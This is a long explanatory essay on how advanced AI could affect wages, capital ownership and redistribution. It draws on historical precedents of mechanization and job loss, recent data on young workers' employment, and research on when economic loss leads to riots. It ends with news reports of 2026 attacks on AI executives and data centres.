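**Comparative advantage.** Thompson's argument about zinc has a counterpart for jobs. In Mohseni's summary, the economics writer Noah Smith thinks people may keep well-paid work because the amount of AI is limited. If a chip can earn $500 an hour designing drugs, its owner will not use it for bookkeeping that earns $20 an hour, so that work is left to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this idea.

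Comparative advantage does not guarantee good wages once computing is plentiful. People will have something to sell, but the price may be less than they need to live on. If the best other use of an extra chip earns only $1 an hour, its owner will use it for bookkeeping for anything above $1, which limits what a human bookkeeper can charge. Smith mentions a worse case, in which energy can be turned into computing and it could be profitable to starve people in order to run more AI.

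Sam Altman believes people will keep a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people. If customers want a singer or nurse because she is human, no machine can do the same work, so the cost of machines does not limit her pay. If output grew tenfold and buyers spent 6% of it on work they wanted done by humans, that spending would equal all of today's wages.

This fails if customers come to prefer the machine or cannot tell the difference. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priests and judges. They note that keeping human judges may become hard to justify if AI judges are clearly fairer.

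In earlier work, Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that technology creates new tasks for people as it automates old ones. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine old operations. "Prompt engineering", for instance, consists of choosing a goal, writing, reading the result and judging it. If machines can do each of those, they can do the new job as soon as it appears. New tasks therefore protect wages only while machines cannot do some of the basic operations.

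Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's paper with the more reassuring claim that most jobs are not important enough to automate. This fairly reflects what he calls an intriguing possibility, but it is little guide to what those jobs would pay. In his model, people keep them because they do the work for less than the computing would cost.

### Who owns enough to live on

People who can no longer live on wages might be able to live on income from property. Suppose AI cuts a household's annual earnings from $60,000 to $5,000 and raises income from shares fivefold. If the household's shares used to pay $30,000 a year, its total income rises from $90,000 to $155,000. If they used to pay $1,500, its total income falls from $61,500 to $12,500. A household with no shares is left with $5,000.

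Many people own little that automation would probably make more valuable. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A cheap house saves its owner rent, but it isn't used to make chips, robots or electricity, so it would probably gain little value from automation.

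Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality grows because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra machines made workers relatively scarce and so raised wages. Under full automation, extra machines would no longer have this effect. Small investors also find it hard to buy into young private companies, and private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have caught up mainly by giving their workers better equipment.

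*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) calls a labor share of zero a "knife-edge" case. It requires either that machines substitute perfectly for people, or that investment stays profitable however much capital already exists. Scarce land or rapid progress could end that profitability, the latter because a chip that is obsolete in two years has to earn back its price quickly. Capital's share might therefore stop rising at 60% or 70%.

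Albrecht is right that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. But he also writes that perfect substitution would make labor worthless, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model it only lowers a worker's wage to the cost of using a machine for the same work. A household that owns no stock can be in trouble even if the capital share stays well below 100%. If the labor share halves, output has to double before total wages return to their original level.

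### Owners who lost their lead

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in charge. He cites the precedent of the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled the political system at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully.

He gives several reasons. The best returns came from factories and railways rather than farmland. Nobody could buy a share of every promising new firm, and many founders started with a small loan and kept ownership of their firms. Landlords did not know what a factory on their land would earn, so they could not charge its owner the full value. Shareholders face a similar problem with managers, who know far more about the business than they do.

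Even if existing owners capture 99% of new wealth in each round of growth, their share of the economy halves after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks they would probably capture less than 50%, and at 50% their share would fall to about 3% after five rounds. But owners whose share halves while the economy grows tenfold are still five times richer. Millidge accepts this and expects people to live better for some time while they lose control of the economy.

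His account of the aristocracy includes no figures on wealth. In Britain, great landowners remained prominent among the very rich until about the 1880s, when cheap imported grain pushed down farm rents. Those who owned coal or city land did much better. The Grosvenor family, which owns large parts of central London, is still among the richest in the country. Owners could stay rich through industrialization if they held the right assets, so the case is better evidence for spreading investments widely than for the idea that owners must lose.

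The industrialists who overtook the landlords were also people. AI systems could overtake human owners in the same way only if they could own property, as Assadi proposes and as Salib and Goldstein also propose. Otherwise the new fortunes would go to other people. Trammell and Patel expect new fortunes to become rarer, because an AI entrepreneur's profits would go to whoever already owned the AI. They think the people who are richest at the transition could end up with nearly everything, while Millidge predicts that today's owners will be overtaken. Much of the difference depends on whether the law lets AI keep what it earns.

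Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions the samurai, whose skill with swords lost its value once conscripts had modern rifles. The samurai also had hereditary stipends, but in 1876 the Japanese government forcibly converted these into bonds, which soon lost much of their value to inflation.

### What redistribution would cost

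In the JVI slides *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek proposes using "a slice" of the extra output to compensate workers. The size of the slice depends on how much output grows and what the payments are meant to achieve. Suppose output was 100 and wages were 60 before AGI, and the labor share then falls to 5%.

| Output after AGI | Total wages | Cost of restoring the old wage total | Cost of restoring workers' 60% share |
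|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 55% of output | 55% of output |
| 200 | 10 | 25% | 55% |
| 500 | 25 | 7% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 55% |

Restoring workers' former earnings is cheap if growth is large but very expensive if it is small. Rich countries already spend about a fifth of output on social programmes, and adding the 25% in the second row would more than double that. The figures also assume that payments go only to people who lost wages, in exact proportion to their losses. If output grew tenfold, distributing the old wage total among everyone, whatever they still earn, would take 6% of output. Keeping workers' relative position would take more than half of output however rich the economy became.

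Taxes on wages could not pay for this, because there would be few wages left to tax. Land and other natural resources cannot move abroad, but Trammell and Patel estimate that they earn only about 5% of world income. Taxing away all of that income would cover the 1% in the last row but not the 7% in the row above.

Trammell and Patel favor a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries. Without coordination, owners would invest where taxes are lower. An investor with equal holdings in two countries could send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor would have twice as much there as in the other country after about a decade. If it earns 100%, a year would be enough. A capital tax would also slow growth. If it cut growth from 18% to 15% a year, output after 20 years would be about 40% lower than without the tax.

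Albrecht's strongest objection is that before full automation, while machines still make workers more productive, a tax that discourages investment leaves workers with fewer machines and lower pay. Trammell and Patel mention an alternative, a flat tax on consumption whose revenue the government pays out equally to everyone. This largely avoids the problem because it does not penalize saving, so it could fund a basic income during the transition. But it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, so they still want to tax large fortunes more heavily.

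Governments could instead protect wages by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this policy, wages keep growing and little output is lost at first, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. If growth is as large as they predict, paying people would cost far less than preserving their jobs, but governments would have to choose to pay. Carvalho doubts that elites would have any reason to support a basic income once they no longer needed workers.

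Even a government that wants to redistribute can tax only the people and property within its jurisdiction. A country whose people own few shares in AI companies, and which hosts few data centres, might lose most of its wage income without gaining a tax base to replace it. Its people would then depend on transfers from the countries where the owners live, and Trammell and Patel consider redistribution on that scale even more utopian than a global capital tax.

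## What past mechanization and today's data show about workers' losses

Economic models show how machines could leave workers poorer, but they are less informative about who bears the losses and how long the losses last. Past mechanization offers some evidence on both. During Britain's industrial revolution, output grew for about two generations before most workers gained much from it.

### Engels' pause

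The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' pause* (2009), named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019) quotes Allen's figures. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (what workers' pay could buy) rose by only 12%. Someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 in 1840. Real wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

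Allen argues that new technology made capital more valuable, so the profit rate doubled. Owners saved much of their profit and built more machines, and eventually there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. Korinek and Suh's "burst of automation" ends similarly, but after about nine years, whereas workers in Britain waited about half a century.

Historians disagree about how bad the pause was. The 12% comes from Charles Feinstein's index. Gregory Clark used different prices and found that wages grew considerably faster. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf objected that most estimates multiply a day's wage by a guess at how many days people worked. They looked instead at men on yearly contracts and found that incomes kept up with output much better. But yearly incomes can rise without work paying better. A laborer who goes from 250 days a year to 300 at the same real daily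 wage earns 20% more.

Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, argued that labor's share of national income hardly changed. Food became more expensive relative to manufactured goods, so a cloth worker's wage could keep pace with the value of the cloth and still buy little more bread. If he is right, the pause is a poor precedent for a collapse in labor's share, but still a good example of a growing economy in which workers' living standards rose slowly.

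### The handloom weavers

An average can also hide a disaster for one trade. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, and hundreds of thousands of people found work weaving it into cotton cloth by hand. Factories then began weaving by machine. The figures below are rough estimates for Britain.

| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Power looms | Weaver's weekly earnings |
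|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | very few | 20 shillings |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,000 | 8 shillings |
| 1830 | 240,000 | more than 55,000 | 6 shillings |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 250,000 | – |

Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so weavers' pay lost less buying power than the last column suggests, but weavers still became very poor. Most of the fall in pay came before 1820, when Britain had only one power loom for every 17 handloom weavers. The trade was easy to learn, and newcomers, including discharged soldiers, kept joining it. Power looms therefore explain why the trade disappeared better than they explain the first collapse in pay.

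The number of weavers did not fall for at least a decade after their earnings had dropped by more than half, so a count of jobs in 1830 would not have shown their losses. Many weavers were too old to start again, and factory owners often preferred to hire women and children.

### What happened to people who lost their jobs

Researchers have to follow individual people for years to learn what became of them, because totals for a trade or a country do not show this.

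Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied American telephone operators, most of whom were young women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. Cities switched at different times, so the economists could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Switching cut the number of young women working as operators in a city by roughly 50–80%. Yet young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have jobs as those before them, because offices, restaurants and other services hired more of them.

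The operators themselves did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced individual women across censuses and found that those who had been operators when their city switched were more likely, a decade later, to have lower-paying work or no job. As they note in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, many young women left paid work anyway when they married. The trade could therefore shrink with less hardship than one full of middle-aged people supporting families.

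After 1990, competition from Chinese factories hurt American manufacturing workers much as automation can, by removing the demand for one kind of work within a few years. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) compared 722 local labor markets up to 2007. To separate the effect of China's growth from that of American firms' own problems, they used Chinese sales to other rich countries to predict which US industries would face more competition. Each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Annual wages per adult fell by roughly $550, while government benefits rose by only about $60.

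In a 2021 follow-up, they found that employment rates and incomes in the affected places were still depressed in 2019, although growth in Chinese imports had leveled off around 2010. In a later study with two other economists, they found that the number of jobs in these places did recover. Most of the recovery came from people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived, and from immigrants, who took jobs in hospitals, schools, shops and hotels. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs. Most stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings.

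Job loss can also shorten lives. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) linked the earnings records of men in Pennsylvania to death records. They studied long-serving employees who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s. They used mass layoffs because a firm that dismisses much of its workforce at once is less likely to be singling out sick workers. In the year after the layoff, the men's death rate was 50–100% higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10–15% higher. For a man who lost his job at 40, this meant losing a year to a year and a half of life.

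These men lost unusually good jobs during a deep recession, so the figures probably overstate the danger for a young office worker. But Martin Browning and Eskild Heinesen found a similar pattern among Danish men whose workplaces closed, even though Denmark has public health care and generous unemployment benefits. Replacing lost wages may therefore prevent only part of the harm.

### Why the next generation can do well

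Young people choose a career after the shock, so they have less to lose. An experienced worker has years of knowledge that may be worth nothing outside her old trade. She may also own a house in a town whose main employer has closed, and she would have to sell it cheaply to move.

She also has less time to benefit from retraining. Suppose a course costs $80,000 in fees and missed pay and raises earnings by $8,000 a year. The course takes ten years to pay for itself. A 25-year-old gains from it for another thirty years, while a 58-year-old retires before breaking even.

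Official statistics can miss this difference. If a town loses 2,000 factory jobs, and twenty years later a hospital and some warehouses have created 2,000 new ones, its employment has recovered. But people who were at school when the factory closed may hold all the new jobs.

Young workers avoid these losses only if the work they move into lasts. Women who became typists instead of operators could expect decades of demand for typing. If AI took over a new occupation every few years, each group of students might finish training just as AI became able to do the job, and everyone would be in the same position as the 58-year-old.

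### The horse

In 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules, most of them working animals. By 1960 engines had taken over their work, and about 3 million were left. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that machines might replace human labor in the same way.

Railways increased the demand for horses, because horses were needed to haul goods and passengers to and from the stations. The internal combustion engine later replaced them on short trips and in the fields. Clark points out that horses could always have kept working at some wage, but this wage eventually fell below the cost of their feed. Wage theory predicts the same danger for people once machines can do all work.

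The comparison between horses and human workers fails in several ways. Horses offered mostly muscle, whereas people could still use their hands, speech and judgment after engines replaced muscle. Horses also had no vote and owned nothing, while people who lose their work to machines could live on income from shares in the companies that make them, if they own enough. The number of horses fell largely because owners stopped breeding them, so we can't infer from the fall how a human population without work would live. Some new work for horses also appeared, and the United States now has more than six million of them, mostly for riding, racing and other recreation. Their owners want a horse in particular, just as some customers may want a human singer or nurse.

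In the past, people always found new work, but every earlier machine left them tasks it could not do. The power loom needed someone to mend broken threads, and the telephone switch could not type a letter. These cases are good evidence that a country can grow richer while some of its workers lose income for decades. They don't show what would happen if machines could do everything. The replacement of horses by engines doesn't show that machines will reach that point, so the prediction has to rest on evidence about what AI will be able to do.

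### Young workers and AI so far

Current AI leaves people plenty to do, so today's labor market should look more like the one the operators faced than the one the horses faced. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use the payroll records of several million Americans. They rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then divide them into five groups.

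Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both started at 100, the first is now at 89, which is 19% less than the second, at 110. The widely reported figure of 19% is this gap, and it does not mean that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the firms studied and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

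Firms produced the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and base pay barely changed. This is almost the reverse of what happened to the weavers, who kept their trade for years while their earnings collapsed. It also differs from the operators' case, in which the experienced women suffered most. But experienced workers today may be less secure than they look, because they could have trouble finding another job if they lost theirs. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI have become less likely to find a job or switch to another one.

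Freelancers have no employer to keep their pay steady. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online marketplace where writers' monthly earnings had fallen 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose 24%.

### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their checks weaken the case. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the estimated decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, falls from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else hurt educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

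Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in their payroll sample but by only about 2 in a national survey, and the 2-point gap is small enough to be due to chance. The payroll sample has few very small firms, so it could miss young people who found work in them.

The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause than AI. He told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were only returning to normal by late 2022. Young people's employment in those occupations then kept falling, to about 17 points below its earlier level relative to the least exposed occupations. Adjusting for remote work lowers the 18-point estimate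 only to 15. This answers his point about timing fairly well, but it doesn't rule out other changes that affected the same occupations after 2022.

Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* points out that only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in September 2023, and that graduates had been losing their job-market advantage since the 2010s. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, which would be unexpected if AI mainly threatened graduates' jobs. But graduates may not be the workers AI mainly threatens. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses a national survey, finds that the fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI was concentrated among young workers without a degree.

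Government records support the Stanford finding better than the surveys do. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, looks at industries within each state. In the 20% of these industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

The graduates of summer 2026 were the first to look for work since AI became common in offices. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared their unemployment with that of graduates in the previous four summers, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted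 a job but had stopped looking or had not yet started. They found some sign, however, that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do from home, which fits Deming's explanation.

Both this result and the Stanford one could be right. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a shop assistant lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed work made up for most of the decline, and total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. But neither the unemployment rate nor a count of jobs measures how much worse off the shop assistant is. Studies of people who graduated in recessions have found that their earnings lagged for about ten years, so a bad start may lower a graduate's earnings for years even if they find work quickly.

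### Evidence from other countries and employers

Results elsewhere are just as mixed. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), Germany's ifo Institute reported in November that the number of 20–24-year-olds in full-time jobs highly exposed to AI had fallen 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. But a September study by the EU agency Eurofound, also described in the article, found that hiring in occupations that use AI heavily had slowed about as much for people aged 30–49 as for the young.

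In Canada, youth hiring has fallen more in jobs less exposed to AI. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for 15–29-year-olds dropped from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. Because hiring fell in both groups, the decline in the second group alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

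Few employers say AI has led them to cut staff. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, according to the Serbian report *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, in Kurir. Of those using AI, 39% had added staff over the previous year and 11% had cut staff. Only 9% of those that made cuts said AI was the main reason, which is about 1% of all the employers using it. The survey could still miss much of the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, because a firm that leaves junior posts unfilled while it grows would count as adding staff.

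The US jobs report of 4 December 2026 shows no mass unemployment either. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and that hourly wages rose 3% over the year, the smallest gain in almost six years. Tighter immigration policy, retirements and high interest rates make it hard to see any effect of AI in these figures, and investment in data centers and other AI projects is creating factory and construction jobs. Unemployment fell to 4% as 178,000 people left the labor force. People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so detecting losses from AI also requires tracking the share of people who have jobs.

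## When economic loss leads to riots and political violence

In 1830 English farm workers began destroying the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. A century later, American telephone operators lost their jobs to mechanical switches but did not attack the switches. A forecast that AI will eliminate jobs is therefore not enough to predict riots.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

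Economists often start with what people give up by fighting. Suppose a farm worker earns 100 a month. An armed gang offers recruits 60 a month from what it steals, and he would need 30 a month to accept the risk of prison or death. Joining is worth 30 to him, so he keeps farming. If his wage falls to 20, he does better by joining, even if he blames nobody for the fall.

People also fight when they expect to gain nothing, because they want to punish or stop someone they hold responsible. To do this, they must be able to identify and reach that person. A tenant farmer loses as much when drought destroys 20 sacks of his grain as when his landlord raises the rent by 20 sacks, but only the rent increase gives him someone to retaliate against.

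Sometimes the authorities are too weak to stop a riot, or unwilling to try. When the police in Montreal went on strike for less than a day on 7 October 1969, crowds looted shops in the city centre, even though wages had not suddenly changed.

| Explanation | Unrest should rise when | Likely targets |
|---|---|---|
| People have little to lose | Pay falls, whoever is to blame | Whatever is worth taking |
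| People blame a culprit | They can connect their loss to someone within reach | The machine, employer or official they blame |
| Authorities are weak or unwilling | Police leave or courts are lenient, even if incomes stay the same | Whatever nobody is guarding |

Most outbreaks involve more than one of these, so researchers look for an event that changed one and left the others mostly alone.

### The Luddites and the riots of 1830

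The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mainly in 1811 and 1812. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where workers had used knitting frames for two centuries. They accused particular employers of cutting pay and making shoddy stockings, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates. People who only wanted to steal would have had no reason to spare those frames, so grievance explains the attacks better than theft does. But many of the workers also had little to lose, because war had closed export markets and bread was expensive.

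Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men in York. Attacks became much rarer, but trade was also recovering, so repression may not fully explain the decline.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) measured how much threshing machines contributed to the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32, which involved more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm worker's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had a threshing machine before the riots. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a machine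 and in 13.6% of those without one.

That difference could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, or something else might have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes on clay had been about as peaceful as others before 1830, but they acquired fewer machines and had fewer riots when the unrest came. Clay soil is unlikely to have prevented riots directly, so the most plausible explanation is that these parishes had fewer machines.

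By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.4 extra riots, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger figure partly reflects poor records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had an advertisement for one. The figure also seems too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which at 6.4 riots each would account for 0.40 riots, but it had only 0.31. The evidence that machines caused riots is good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

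The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Both results suggest that people riot less when they have another way to make a living, though they are more tentative because they don't use the soil method. If AI could do all work, displaced workers would have no other jobs to move to.

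The authorities' response may also have affected how far the riots spread. In October 1830 a court in Kent sentenced the first machine-breakers to three days in prison, and some magistrates in Norfolk asked farmers to stop using the machines. The riots spread that autumn, though news of the rioters' early successes could have spread them even without this leniency. A new government then rebuked the lenient magistrates. Soldiers put down the riots, and special courts passed 252 death sentences. The state carried out 19 of these and shipped nearly 500 people to Australia.

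A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* claimed that people in the riot areas were slower to adopt new technology and patented less for decades afterwards. The published article does not repeat this claim, so the claim is weak evidence that riots can hold a technology back.

### Lost trade and rebellion in China

For centuries boats carried grain north along China's Grand Canal, and boatmen, porters and innkeepers made their living from the traffic. In the nineteenth century the government moved the shipments to sea routes and abandoned the canal. In *Rebel on the Canal*, Cao and Chen (2022) used records of 575 counties over 262 years to compare counties along the canal with the others. After the canal closed, rebelliousness rose by an additional 117% in the canal counties. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, historians report that many of the unemployed canal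 workers joined gangs and rebels.

Even so, rebellions remained rare, and most counties had none in most years. In an early version of the paper, Cao estimated the increase at 0.009 rebellions per county per year, about 122% of the average. A county at the average rate would have gone from one rebellion about every 135 years to one about every 60.

Comparing the two groups of counties removes the effect of anything that hit all of China equally, such as a weaker central government, but other changes specific to the canal could still affect the result. For example, officials may have policed the route less because the court no longer needed it. The early version considered several rival explanations and favored the loss of trade.

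### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2013) found that falling wages and rising wealth can both increase violence, based on Colombia's civil war. Lower wages make people readier to take things by force, which they call the "opportunity cost effect", and rising wealth gives people more to take, which they call the "rapacity effect". Growing coffee requires many workers, while pumping oil requires few. Prices for both depend largely on world markets, so fighting in one Colombian district is unlikely to change them.

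When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in the municipalities that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, local government revenue and violence both rose in the oil region. Poverty therefore can't be the whole explanation, since the oil boom should then have made that region calmer. According to the published abstract, reprinted in Dube and Vargas's *Choques en los Precios de los Productos Básicos y Conflicto Civil*, the same pattern holds in six other agricultural and natural resource sectors.

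AI could produce both effects in the same place. Return to the farm worker who earns 100 and could get 60 from the gang, with a risk he counts as 30:

- If his wage falls to 60, joining is still worth only 30, so he keeps working.
- If the gang's payment rises to 100 and his wage stays at 100, joining is worth 70, so he keeps working.
- If both things happen, he compares a wage of 60 with 70 from the gang, and he joins.

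A fall in the value of work and a rise in the value of chips, power stations and land might therefore cause violence in combination, even if neither would alone. Colombia's experience applies to AI only if armed groups can seize the new wealth. They can extort money from a mayor with an oil budget, but if they captured a data centre, they probably wouldn't know how to run it, and the owner could lock the software remotely. They could still extort the owner by threatening to cut the data centre's power lines. Colombia also already had guerrillas and paramilitaries looking for recruits, which most rich countries don't have.

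A basic income would affect the two motives differently. A worker who joins a gang gives up his wage but might keep an unconditional payment, so the payment would deter him less than a wage of the same size. The state could strengthen the deterrent by stopping payments to people convicted of violence. A basic income might also reduce resentment, which is not part of the farm worker's calculation.

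### Budget cuts, bank failures and votes

Governments can themselves cause unrest by cutting spending. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and anarchy*, studied budget cuts in Europe between 1919 and 2008. A recession could lead to both cuts and protests, so they used neighboring countries' past budget policies to isolate the effect of the government's own decision. Spending cuts fueled protests much more than tax rises did. One possible reason is that cuts fall mostly on people who depend on the state and have less to lose. Having an obvious culprit does not explain the difference, because people can blame the government for either.

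It is less clear which kinds of country are most at risk. Ponticelli and Voth (2011), an earlier version of the 2020 article, found that democracies and autocracies reacted similarly, but another abstract of the 2020 article reports the link only in democracies. The 2011 version also found that governments quickly reversed their budget policies when austerity led to unrest.

This research matters for AI because a government that depends on wage taxes might have to cut benefits just as more people needed them. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth argued that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. England already had poor relief in 1830, but it was under heavy strain.

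Angry people may vote differently instead of rioting. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) found that far-right parties increased their vote share by 30% on average after a financial crisis, so a party with 10% of the vote would rise to 13%. They studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870, according to their VoxEU summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises*. They saw nothing similar after ordinary recessions or after severe economic shocks that did not start in the financial system.

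The size of the loss therefore can't be the whole explanation. Voters may react more strongly to a banking crisis because they see it as somebody's fault, and a collapse in wages that people blame on a few AI companies could provoke the same reaction. But voters don't always punish those who caused the loss. Funke and colleagues note that the far right often blames minorities or foreigners. Voters also don't necessarily turn to parties that promise to redistribute wealth. Naked Capitalism's reprint of the summary, *The Political Aftermath of Financial Crises*, reports that the far left did not gain as much as the far right.

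### Heavy losses without a revolt

Anyone who studies only riots will overestimate how often job losses lead to them. Caprettini and Voth's figures imply that about 74% of the parishes known to have a threshing machine had no riot. Caprettini and Voth also describe social unrest over technological unemployment as rare so far. In their view, telephone operators and secretaries lost their jobs more gradually and were a small part of the workforce, while threshing had supported farm workers in most English counties for months of every year.

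American factory towns that lost work to Chinese imports did not rise up, though many of their workers never earned as much again. Job losses were more severe in East Germany, where employment fell by about a third within a few years of the collapse of communism in 1989. People there went on strike and marched, but they did not try to overthrow the new government. West Germany paid for early retirement, retraining and unemployment benefits on a huge scale, and more than a million easterners moved west.

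There was still some violence. In 1991 a gunman murdered Detlev Rohwedder, who ran the agency that was selling or closing East German firms, and the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, claimed responsibility. In August 1992 crowds in Rostock spent several nights attacking a building that housed asylum seekers and Vietnamese workers, who had not caused the factory closures. The police withdrew at one point. A forecaster should treat a general revolt, the murder of a prominent person and attacks on minorities as separate outcomes, since the last two can happen without the first.

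### Attacks on AI companies and data centres in 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councilman Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported. Some residents opposed the centre because of pollution and its use of water and electricity. These details come from Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian report on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Exame knew of no arrest as of late October.

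Prosecutors allege that on 10 April, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he carried a document warning of "our impending extinction" from AI. He pleaded not guilty in May. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and that the judge agreed to an evaluation.

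Two groups that warn about the dangers of AI, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, distanced themselves from the attack. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had posted about 34 messages on PauseAI's forum. PauseAI found no explicit call to violence in them.

Two days after the fire, police arrested a man and a woman for allegedly firing a gun outside Altman's house, according to The Week's *AI*, which gives no motive. Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

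Several other incidents followed or came to light later:

- **Arizona, June.** A 23-year-old man allegedly put an explosive device in an electrical substation that serves data centres in Mesa. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) puts the damage at $150,000 and the trial date at 10 March, but mentions no motive.
- **An AI lab, September.** Protesters ransacked the lab and left graffiti calling on people to "Burn the Data Centers", as Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported.
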